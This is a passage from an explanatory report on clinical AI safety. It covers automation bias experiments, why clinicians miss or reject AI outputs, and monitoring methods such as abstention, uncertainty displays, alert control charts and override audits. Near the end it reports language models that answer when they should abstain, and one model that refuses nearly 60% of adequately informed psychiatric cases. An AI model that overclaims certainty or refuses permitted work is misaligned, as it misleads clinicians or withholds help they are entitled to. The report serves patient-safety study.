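Some recalls require a hospital to stop using a device until the maker repairs or replaces it. Others let people keep using it. Tandem's recall was a correction, so patients kept their pumps and updated the app. Clinicians who hear only that a tool has been recalled therefore don't know whether to switch it off, update it or keep using it with extra care.

A vendor can also withdraw a model for commercial reasons. Companies that sell language models regularly retire old versions, and a hospital's note-drafting software may depend on one of them. If the software requests a retired model, it may display an error, which is easy to see. If the vendor redirects the request to a newer model, the software keeps producing drafts, but they may leave out different things. A doctor who has learned over six months that the old model tended to miss medication changes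 might keep checking for those and overlook what the new model omits.

Replacing a risk model can also suddenly change how many alerts staff get. A score of 30 from the new version may not mean the same as a 30 from the old one, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold could get far more alerts or far fewer. Extra alerts would annoy staff and lead to complaints, but a drop would probably please them, so they may not report it.

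Sometimes a hospital switches a tool off itself, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alert in April 2020. A planned shutdown allows time to tell staff. But a nurse who was on leave that week, or a temporary doctor who had used the same record system elsewhere, could have kept treating the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient didn't have sepsis.

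## How often do clinicians catch a wrong output?

A wrong answer is harder to deal with than a tool that stops working, because the clinician has usually seen the answer before deciding. In recent experiments, doctors avoided repeating the tool's mistake in 20% to 75% of cases. They tended to do better when they knew the task well and could check the answer quickly.

### How researchers measure the harm

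In the standard experiment, clinicians judge cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. They see some cases without AI, some with a correct AI output and some with a deliberately wrong one. The harm from wrong outputs is the drop in accuracy compared with no AI. For example, if doctors are right in 75% of cases on their own, 85% with correct outputs and 60% with wrong outputs, the wrong outputs lower their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

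Some studies have no group without AI, so they compare wrong advice with correct advice. In this example the gap would be 25 points, which overstates the harm from wrong advice because 10 of those points are the benefit of correct advice.

Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong output is also misleading, since they may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they saw it and 39% of the time if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion explains at most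 about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in such a small study.

### Wrong advice from language models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 written questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, and could change their own answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%) and abandoned it in 17.

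Doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

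That average includes three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been even larger. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap comes from correct advice helping the other doctors.

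How a model presents its answer can matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes, in different formats.

| What the radiologists saw | How often they gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
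|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 25–31% | +5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five possible diagnoses, the likeliest first | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 30% | +12.2 points |

A list of possible diagnoses may be less safe than it seems. It shows uncertainty, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of a sixth. The model didn't make the same mistakes in every format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

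One large experiment seems to contradict these results. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and wrong AI suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall, although the researchers credit the doctors' expertise. In the same paper, members of the public, who had an easier task and started at about 70%, lost up to 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

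### Earlier experiments with images

The best-known experiment on this problem dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

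| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These large drops probably overstate the harm, because the middle column shows accuracy with correct advice, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear. The radiologists might have scored below 80% on their own.

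Doctors follow wrong advice from people as well as from AI. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues showed 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine doctors chest X-rays with advice. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Roy and colleagues note that wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice still misled them. Clinicians who say they distrust AI may therefore be no less likely to follow its wrong advice than those who like it.

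*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies.

### Why explanations often fail to protect readers

Developers often add an explanation so that clinicians can see when a model is going wrong. For an X-ray, this is usually a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the answer.

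Jabbour and colleagues tested how well clinicians catch wrong AI outputs in a 2023 *JAMA* study of 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI models were systematically biased, including one that was biased towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with a biased model and by 9.1 points when the biased model came with a heat map, a difference that could be due to chance.

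The heat maps could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bone, but few clinicians seem to have taken this as a warning. Even a sensible-looking heat map is weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. If it highlights the bottom of the right lung, the model may have found pneumonia there or mistaken fluid for pneumonia. In another study, cited by Chanda and colleagues, heat maps made radiologists defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

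Citations can mislead in the same way. In the dermatology study, doctors rated whether each passage supported the model's answer. Doctors whose own answer was correct kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no passage supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. These numbers are small, though, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. Some may have found a passage convincing because they already believed the answer.

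Explanations sometimes help. Spitzer's radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), dermatologists did better with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone. But the primary care doctors in Xu's experiment gained most from a bare prediction and least from a written explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

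Whether clinicians catch a wrong output may depend partly on how easy the AI's explanation is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. If a model writes that a tumour contains fat, a radiologist can look for fat on the scan. A heat map doesn't give the radiologist a specific finding to check.

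### Where the clinician's attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey, two psychologists who study automation, reviewed experiments from aviation, medicine and the military and in 2010 offered a better explanation for missed errors than carelessness. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their view that over-reliance is a problem of how people divide their attention.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a result of limited attention. A clinician has several tasks at once, and an automated task that has gone well for weeks seems to need little attention. The clinician therefore checks the tool less often and more briefly, and gives more attention to tasks that can't proceed without a person. Automation bias arises in a similar way when a clinician relies on a tool's advice instead of searching for evidence. A doctor may even look at a blood result that contradicts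 the advice without taking it in.

Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone didn't remove them. That makes sense if moving attention away from a reliable tool is usually a good decision. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. A clinician who checks every output will find an error about every 7 minutes of checking if the tool is wrong 30% of the time, as in the main part of Dratsch's experiment, but only about every 200 minutes if it is wrong 1% of the time. Few nurses can spare that much time, and other patients would suffer if they spent it on checks.

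### What changes the catch rate

If this account is right, clinicians will catch a smaller share of errors as a tool gets better. AHRQ also warns that when a model rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes. A better tool can still be safer overall. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, so 40 get through. An improved version is wrong in 20 cases and clinicians catch only 20% of the errors, so 16 get through. Patients are safer with the improved version, even though clinicians catch only 4 errors and so add very little protection.

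Seeing an error may not make a clinician vigilant again either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether anyone had tested the system, and suspect most assumed it made no errors.

Experience usually helps clinicians catch wrong outputs. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both with and without it. Xu and colleagues also found that medical students deferred to the AI more than the primary care doctors did on the same photographs.

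But skilled clinicians don't always catch a wrong output. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. The best readers had more accuracy to lose, and the software's failure to mark a cancer may have reassured them.

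It is not clear that a heavier workload makes clinicians miss more wrong outputs. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI and with and without time pressure. They reported that experts gave up a correct estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. On a real ward, a lack of time may matter more, because staff can skip the check altogether. AHRQ points out that hospitals often bring in AI to save time, and that clinicians may save it by reviewing the output less carefully.

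*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research that found clinicians are also more likely to accept a wrong output when it is hard to verify. A doctor can check an allergy in a draft note by asking the patient, but can't check a 12% risk of death from the outcome, because the patient's survival doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

Finally, it matters whether clinicians judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues counted doctors as deferential if they were right only when the AI was. With written explanations, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. But a doctor who couldn't diagnose the harder cases would also count as deferential. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis but late ones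 hardly helped, perhaps because doctors had already settled on an answer.

### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians can also reject a correct output. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* describes experienced clinicians who dismiss AI predictions because they prefer established methods, and others who reject a prediction without much thought because it contradicts their intuition.

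Doctors can reject correct advice more often than they are misled by wrong advice. In Chanda's study, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right in 171 decisions. The doctors switched to the correct answer in 110 of them and rejected it in 61. They abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one only 17 times. The two failure rates were almost identical, at about 35%, but the model was usually right, so the doctors had many more chances to reject good advice.

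A general warning to be sceptical could therefore backfire. Suppose it had prevented half of the 17 harmful changes but also a fifth of the 110 helpful ones. The doctors would have avoided 8 or 9 errors but made 22 others.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first diagnosed ear images without AI help, and their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They then accepted the AI's diagnosis in 79% of these disagreements. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right only 32% of the time. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than trainees, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did.

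Rejecting alerts is more reasonable when a tool gives many false alarms. When 12% of alerts are correct, as with the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, a nurse who dismisses every alert will be right 88% of the time. Dismissing alerts easily becomes a habit, and the nurse will eventually dismiss one for a patient who has sepsis.

### Why results can still improve overall

Many of these experiments found that AI helped on average, even though clinicians missed many of its errors. In Chanda's study, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI. In Cusacovich's, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. That comparison favored the AI because doctors without it couldn't look anything up, and the assistant's maker took part in the research. The pathologists' estimates in Rosbach's experiment also improved overall.

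The earlier example shows how this can happen. Doctors are right in 75% of cases on their own, 85% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, doctors who use it will be right in 82.5% of cases (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60%). The tool would have to be wrong more than 40% of the time before doctors did better without it. But the tool helps some patients and harms others, and a doctor working alone would have correctly diagnosed some of those it harms.

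*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A 2025 review of 52 studies, which Medical Economics cites, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. In Spitzer's experiment, the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Clinicians who check an accurate model will catch some of its errors but also overrule some of its correct answers, and they can overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

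### Why the figures may not hold on a ward

The main weakness of this evidence is that errors were far more common in the test cases than they are in practice. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch's main set and for half of the cases given to the doctors in Pakistan who received faulty advice. Participants who notice a few errors may start to look for more. A ward nurse whose tool has been right for a month has no such reason to check, so the catch rate in practice could be lower.

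The mix of patients also changes how people behave. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers. Without AI, they caught many more of the cancers than the original readers had in routine screening, but they also flagged many more healthy women, presumably because they expected to find cancer. Knowing that a researcher will mark their answers can also make people more careful.

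Other features of experiments could make clinicians look worse at catching errors than they are. A wrong answer in a study hurts nobody, so participants have less reason to check, as *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests based on face-matching experiments. Most participants also see only a short description or an image. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, repeat a test or ask a colleague, and may see the patient get worse in a way that contradicts the tool.

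Evidence from real care is scarce and mostly concerns older software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians caught about three-quarters of these errors, and 10% of the errors led to unnecessary drugs. That catch rate is better than in most of the experiments, but a trained doctor can check a heart tracing in seconds. Roy and colleagues cite a large study in which readers performed worse with older mammography software (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919).

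A similar study of a modern tool would be slow and expensive. Researchers can't plant errors in the care of real patients, so they have to wait for the tool to make them. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, they would need about 5,000 cases to collect 100 errors that staff could have caught, and they would have to establish the right answer in each case independently of both the tool and the clinician.

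## Which checks help busy staff notice a failure?

Nobody on a busy ward can fully check every output, so a workable check must either take seconds or be done by software or by someone who can review many cases at once. The table lists bedside checks first, and its times are rough estimates.

| Check | Who does it | Time | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the output | Clinician | Little, if the clinician would assess the patient anyway | Randomised experiments, with mixed results |
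| Four fixed questions about the output | Clinician | 20 seconds | Recommended only |
| Verifying the claims that would change treatment | Clinician | 30 seconds a claim | Recommended only |
| Uncertainty displays and abstention | Software | Seconds to read, longer for cases it hands back | Experiments with mock cases |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Software | None until it flags a case | Tests on stored scans |
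| Charts of alert counts | Department | Minutes a week | Similar charts tested on stored X-rays |
| Override tracking and audits | Department | Hours a month | Mostly recommended only |
| Comparing outputs with outcomes | Hospital analysts | Hours to days a month | One hospital ran it on live data for a year |

### Judging the case first

A clinician who decides what is wrong with the patient before opening the tool's output can check the output against that judgment. A few words in the notes are enough, such as "probably pneumonia, not heart failure". *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends making this independent assessment first, and Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record one in every case.

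The evidence that judging first improves decisions is weak. In the skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors who judged first were less likely to defer to the AI, but their final accuracy was about the same. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 75% with ordinary reference material, 82% when they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mainly tested good advice, while judging first is supposed to help when the advice is bad.

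The order may also have affected the AI. In this trial, the model's answer often included all of the clinician's diagnoses if the clinician answered first. Someone who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down their own judgement but not type it into the model.

Simply telling people to think again may not help. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which cognitive forcing, techniques for making people stop and question their first idea, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

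Clinicians also can't judge first when they use the tool to choose which patients to look at. A radiologist, for example, can't assess 30 waiting scans before the software sorts them. Where clinicians can judge first, the most dependable benefit is a record of every disagreement between them and the tool, which the department can study later.

### Four questions about the output

Many of the failures in earlier sections leave a clue that takes a few seconds to find, if the clinician knows where to look.

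| Question | Where to look | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the right patient? | Name and date of birth, or a feature such as a metal hip | A misfiled scan or result |
| Are the inputs fresh? | Time of the last update and the latest blood test | A frozen score or missing data |
| Is the tool meant for this patient? | The intended-use statement, and the patient's age and past operations | Use on a patient the tool doesn't suit |
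| Does the output fit the clinical picture? | The patient, or the original scan | Any large error, including one caused by bias |

Suppose a patient's risk score is low at noon, but the patient is sweating and breathing 28 times a minute. The nurse checks that the name is correct, then sees that the score was last updated at 6.05 a.m. The score is almost six hours old, so the nurse can set it aside without knowing anything about the model. At 20 seconds a patient, asking all four questions about five patients takes less than two minutes.

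Comparing the tool's output with the clinical picture is the most powerful check and the least reliable. It can expose errors that can't be detected from the inputs, but it depends on the clinician's skill, and a clinician who has already seen a reassuring score may look less carefully.

A mismatch is a reason to gather more evidence before rejecting the output. In the study of ear images, clinicians were right only 32% of the time when they rejected the AI's diagnosis. The sepsis paper recommends a "diagnostic time-out", a short pause to reconsider when the output conflicts with the patient's condition. The clinician might repeat a measurement or look at the scan again. Amoei and colleagues suggest having a second clinician independently judge cases where the first disagrees with the model. Nobody seems to have tested whether these questions together help staff catch more errors.

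### Checking only what would change treatment

An AI summary of a patient's record can contain 60 facts. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take half an hour. But perhaps only four of them would change what the doctor does today, such as an allergy, a blood thinner, a kidney result and a drug dose, and checking those would take two minutes.

The doctor needs to check details such as allergies and doses against a source that the AI didn't write. For an allergy, that could be the patient, and for a dose, it could be the original prescription. An earlier AI summary is no use because it may contain the same mistake.

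This method misses omissions if the doctor looks up only what the summary mentions. A short, fixed list of things to look up solves part of the problem. A doctor who always looks up allergies, current drugs and recent changes in treatment will notice if the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy as easily as if it invents one.

The shortcut also leaves errors in the summary. If 12% of the facts were wrong, as a detector estimated for one hospital's summary tool, the 56 unchecked facts would include about seven errors. They may not matter today, but a clinician who signs the summary adds them to the patient's record.

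### Software that shows its uncertainty

An uncertainty display shows a model's answer and how confident the model is in it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested one on a routine pharmacy task, checking that the pills in a bottle match the prescription. The software analysed each photograph 50 times, randomly switching off different parts of the model each time. The model was fairly confident if nearly every run named the same drug, and close to guessing if the runs disagreed.

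Fifteen pharmacists saw a chart of these results. Another 15 saw only whether features such as colour and shape matched. Everyone also checked 100 bottles without AI. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
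| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The first row shows the most dangerous situation, because a patient could go home with the wrong drug. The display seems to have helped, but each pharmacist saw only two such bottles with AI advice, so the percentages represent 25 and 23 right decisions out of 30. That difference is too small to prove anything.

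Pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty also rejected about 6% of the bottles it had correctly approved, compared with 1% in the other group. In a pharmacy, each of these rejections would mean a needless second check. However, pharmacists with the display were usually faster.

Displaying an AI tool's certainty can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies of such displays. In one, the display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high.

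### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model can give an answer with high confidence even when a scan is unlike any it was trained on. Separate software can check for such scans by comparing each new scan with a large set of earlier ones.

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this at two NHS trusts, using stored chest X-rays and two commercial AI tools. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring software. The software converted each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance and flagged X-rays whose numbers were far from the usual range. It flagged a small share, mostly because of image-quality problems that staff could fix. A radiographer who gets such a warning immediately could repeat the X-ray before the patient leaves.

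A tool can be right about an unusual scan, so someone has to decide how unusual a scan must be to trigger a warning. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which used scans from 73 sites in eight countries, explains why this is difficult. To set the threshold, developers need examples of the tool failing, but a good tool rarely fails, and finding its failures by hand is slow. They may have to start again after an update.

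### Tools that decline doubtful cases

Some tools go further and abstain, giving no answer in doubtful cases and leaving the decision to the clinician. This should prevent clinicians from following bad advice, as long as they then decide as well as they would have without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read cases of patients with sudden breathing failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. After three cases without AI, one group saw all of the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers the decisions where the AI was wrong or abstained.

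| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. When the AI abstained instead, clinicians regained 5 of those points, almost entirely by avoiding unneeded treatment. They still missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, and 11 points more often than without AI. Missing a needed treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unneeded one.

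The clinicians had all ticked a box to confirm that a missing AI prediction did not indicate whether the disease was present, but many seem to have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent. The researchers also suggest that the predictions on the screen came to mind more easily. If the AI reports likely pneumonia but gives no prediction for heart failure, a doctor may prescribe antibiotics and forget the diuretic.

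When using AI, clinicians who had used AI decision tools before missed treatments only 2 percentage points more often than without it, while the others missed them 13 points more often. Practice with these tools might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small for a firm comparison.

A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, while hospital software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model that reads images from inside the gut was 68% accurate on all the images and 85% accurate on the quarter it was most confident about, but it found only 61% of the abnormalities in that quarter. Experts would have to read the other three-quarters.

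Language models often answer when they should abstain. The models in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) abstained in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought they should. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric cases and told them they could decline. Most still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts thought had too little information. One model declined more often, but it also refused nearly 60% of the cases that had enough. If a language model gives no warning, that is therefore very weak evidence that its answer is right.

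### Counting alerts

Some failures that staff can't see at the bedside show up clearly in a weekly count. A control chart plots such a count over time, with limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the aim as separating ordinary variation from changes with a particular cause.

Suppose a risk score gives an average of 40 alerts a week across a hospital. If alerts occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 6.3. Control charts commonly place the limits three standard deviations from the average:

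Lower limit = 40 − 3 × √40 ≈ 21

Upper limit = 40 + 3 × √40 ≈ 59

A steady tool would cross one of these limits by chance about once in five years. If the tool gives only 15 alerts one week, something has almost certainly changed, because a steady tool has less than a one in 100,000 chance of giving so few. If the hospital had its usual number of patients and nobody altered the alert threshold, the most likely cause is a broken data feed, such as blood results no longer reaching the model.

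Limits set two standard deviations from the average would catch smaller changes but give two or three false alarms a year. Weekly alert counts also vary more than this calculation assumes, for example because of winter infections, so a hospital should check the limits against its own past counts. A single ward usually has too few alerts for a useful chart. With limits at three standard deviations, the lower limit is above zero only if the ward averages more than nine alerts a week, so on a quieter ward even a week without alerts would look normal.

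After an alarm, someone has to find the cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends involving the developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians, so a false alarm can take up many people's time.

### A failure that the count can't show

Now suppose the feed works but the model slowly gets worse. Of the 40 weekly alerts, 12 are true and 28 are false. The tool catches 12 of the 15 patients who deteriorate each week, a sensitivity of 80%, and misses three. If sensitivity falls to 70%, it catches an average of 10.5 and misses 4.5.

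The number of missed patients has risen by half, but total alerts have fallen only from 40 to about 38, so the chart shows nothing unusual. Even if nothing else changed, the hospital would need more than two and a half years of counts to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By then the tool would have missed about 200 extra patients.

Analysts would detect the fall much sooner if they knew which patients had deteriorated and whether the tool had flagged them. For the same chance of detecting it, they would need data on about 137 patients who deteriorated. At 15 a week, that would take about nine weeks.

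Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, did this with live data in Amsterdam. Their model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. For a year, the model ran hidden from doctors while the researchers compared its predictions for 3,035 emergency visits with the actual results. They charted the model's AUC every month, and it averaged 0.78 and stayed within its limits.

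The charts showed that the share of patients admitted to hospital had fallen below its normal range, perhaps because patients were less severely ill as the pandemic eased. The model still worked, so an alarm about a change in the patients doesn't prove that a tool is failing. The performance charts were not very sensitive, though. The monthly AUC varied from 0.68 to 0.86 without setting off an alarm, probably because only about 34 cultures a month were positive.

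Blood cultures are an unusually easy case because the laboratory reports the right answer within days. For many tools, somebody has to read patients' records to find out what happened. A correct alert may also look false if a nurse responds to it and the patient recovers. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that many health systems lack the expertise for routine monitoring, and that regulators encourage it without specifying methods. In radiology, Stogiannos and colleagues report that vendors don't always monitor their tools after sale.

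### What override rates mean

An override rate is the share of a tool's outputs that clinicians reject. It is easy to collect if staff accept or reject each output on a screen. Khashu recommends tracking it and letting clinicians override a tool without penalty, but nobody has yet tested this proposal.

A high override rate often means that a tool gives too many poor alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46–96% of medication alerts. But clinicians also override good advice. The paper, from a company that works on such systems, lists five reasons for overrides, only some of which suggest a fault in the tool: the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, disagrees with the advice, lacks time to act on it, has to follow a local protocol, or doesn't feel skilled enough to carry it out.

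A low override rate is harder to interpret. Suppose staff on two wards each override 20 of 1,000 outputs. On one ward the tool made 20 errors and staff caught them all, while on the other it made 100 and staff caught 20. The override rate is 2% on both wards, but staff on the second missed 80 errors.

To tell the two wards apart, someone has to review a sample of the outputs that staff accepted, ideally without seeing the tool's answer first. In 100 accepted outputs from each ward, the reviewer would expect to find no errors on the first and about eight on the second. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a similar argument from Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI. A hospital can't learn how often a clinician catches serious errors just by requiring the clinician to look at an X-ray, so it has to audit the check itself.

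A change in how often staff agree with the AI can be more informative than the rate itself. Luis and colleagues had radiographers at one trust and trainee radiologists at another accept or reject the AI's findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed steady at one trust and rose at the other. The AI had not changed and the X-rays were a random sample, so the rise probably came from a change in the readers. The researchers suspect growing automation bias, but the readers may also have learned to overlook harmless differences.

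If clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, a department can check the cases where the two disagree. In the invented example by Amoei and colleagues, a clinician and a model diagnose the same 1,000 cases, and exactly one of them is wrong in 140. Sending those disagreements to a second clinician would expose 140 of the 155 cases in which either made a mistake. But the second clinician would have 140 extra cases to review, and the first would have to judge all 1,000 without help, so the tool might save no time.

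### Auditing the patients nobody flagged

Override rates don't cover patients for whom the tool gave no alert. The simplest way to find misses is to review a random sample of these patients' records, but this is inefficient. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the tool missed 10 of the 865 patients it did not flag. A reviewer who read 50 of those 865 records would find none of the 10 more than half the time.

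Staff can find the most serious misses more quickly by starting with bad outcomes. A department can list every patient who had a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care and check which of them the tool had flagged beforehand. This overlooks patients whom a nurse rescued in time without an alert, so a small random sample of records is still useful. An imaging department can similarly review cancers found after the AI marked a scan as normal.

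### Reporting a suspected failure

A single odd output may mean little, but it could be the fifth that week. Staff can find that out only if people report what they see, including errors they catch before harm occurs.

A useful report gives the tool's name and version, the time, the output, the inputs the tool seems to have used, what the clinician thinks the right answer was and why, and whether the error affected the patient. It is best to save the output immediately, because a language model may answer differently the next time and a risk score may update within minutes. Monitoring data can disappear too. Luis and colleagues lost part of their results from one trust because the system kept the raw data for only 30 days.

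The first people to tell are those treating the patient and the person in charge of the ward, since other patients may depend on the same tool. The next step is to report the failure in the hospital's incident system and to the team responsible for the tool, who can compare reports from different wards and contact the vendor.

Staff can also send reports outside the hospital. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 ECRI extended it to include errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The service is free and confidential. ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. If they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. ECRI asks hospitals to keep using the other required channels, including state and federal ones.

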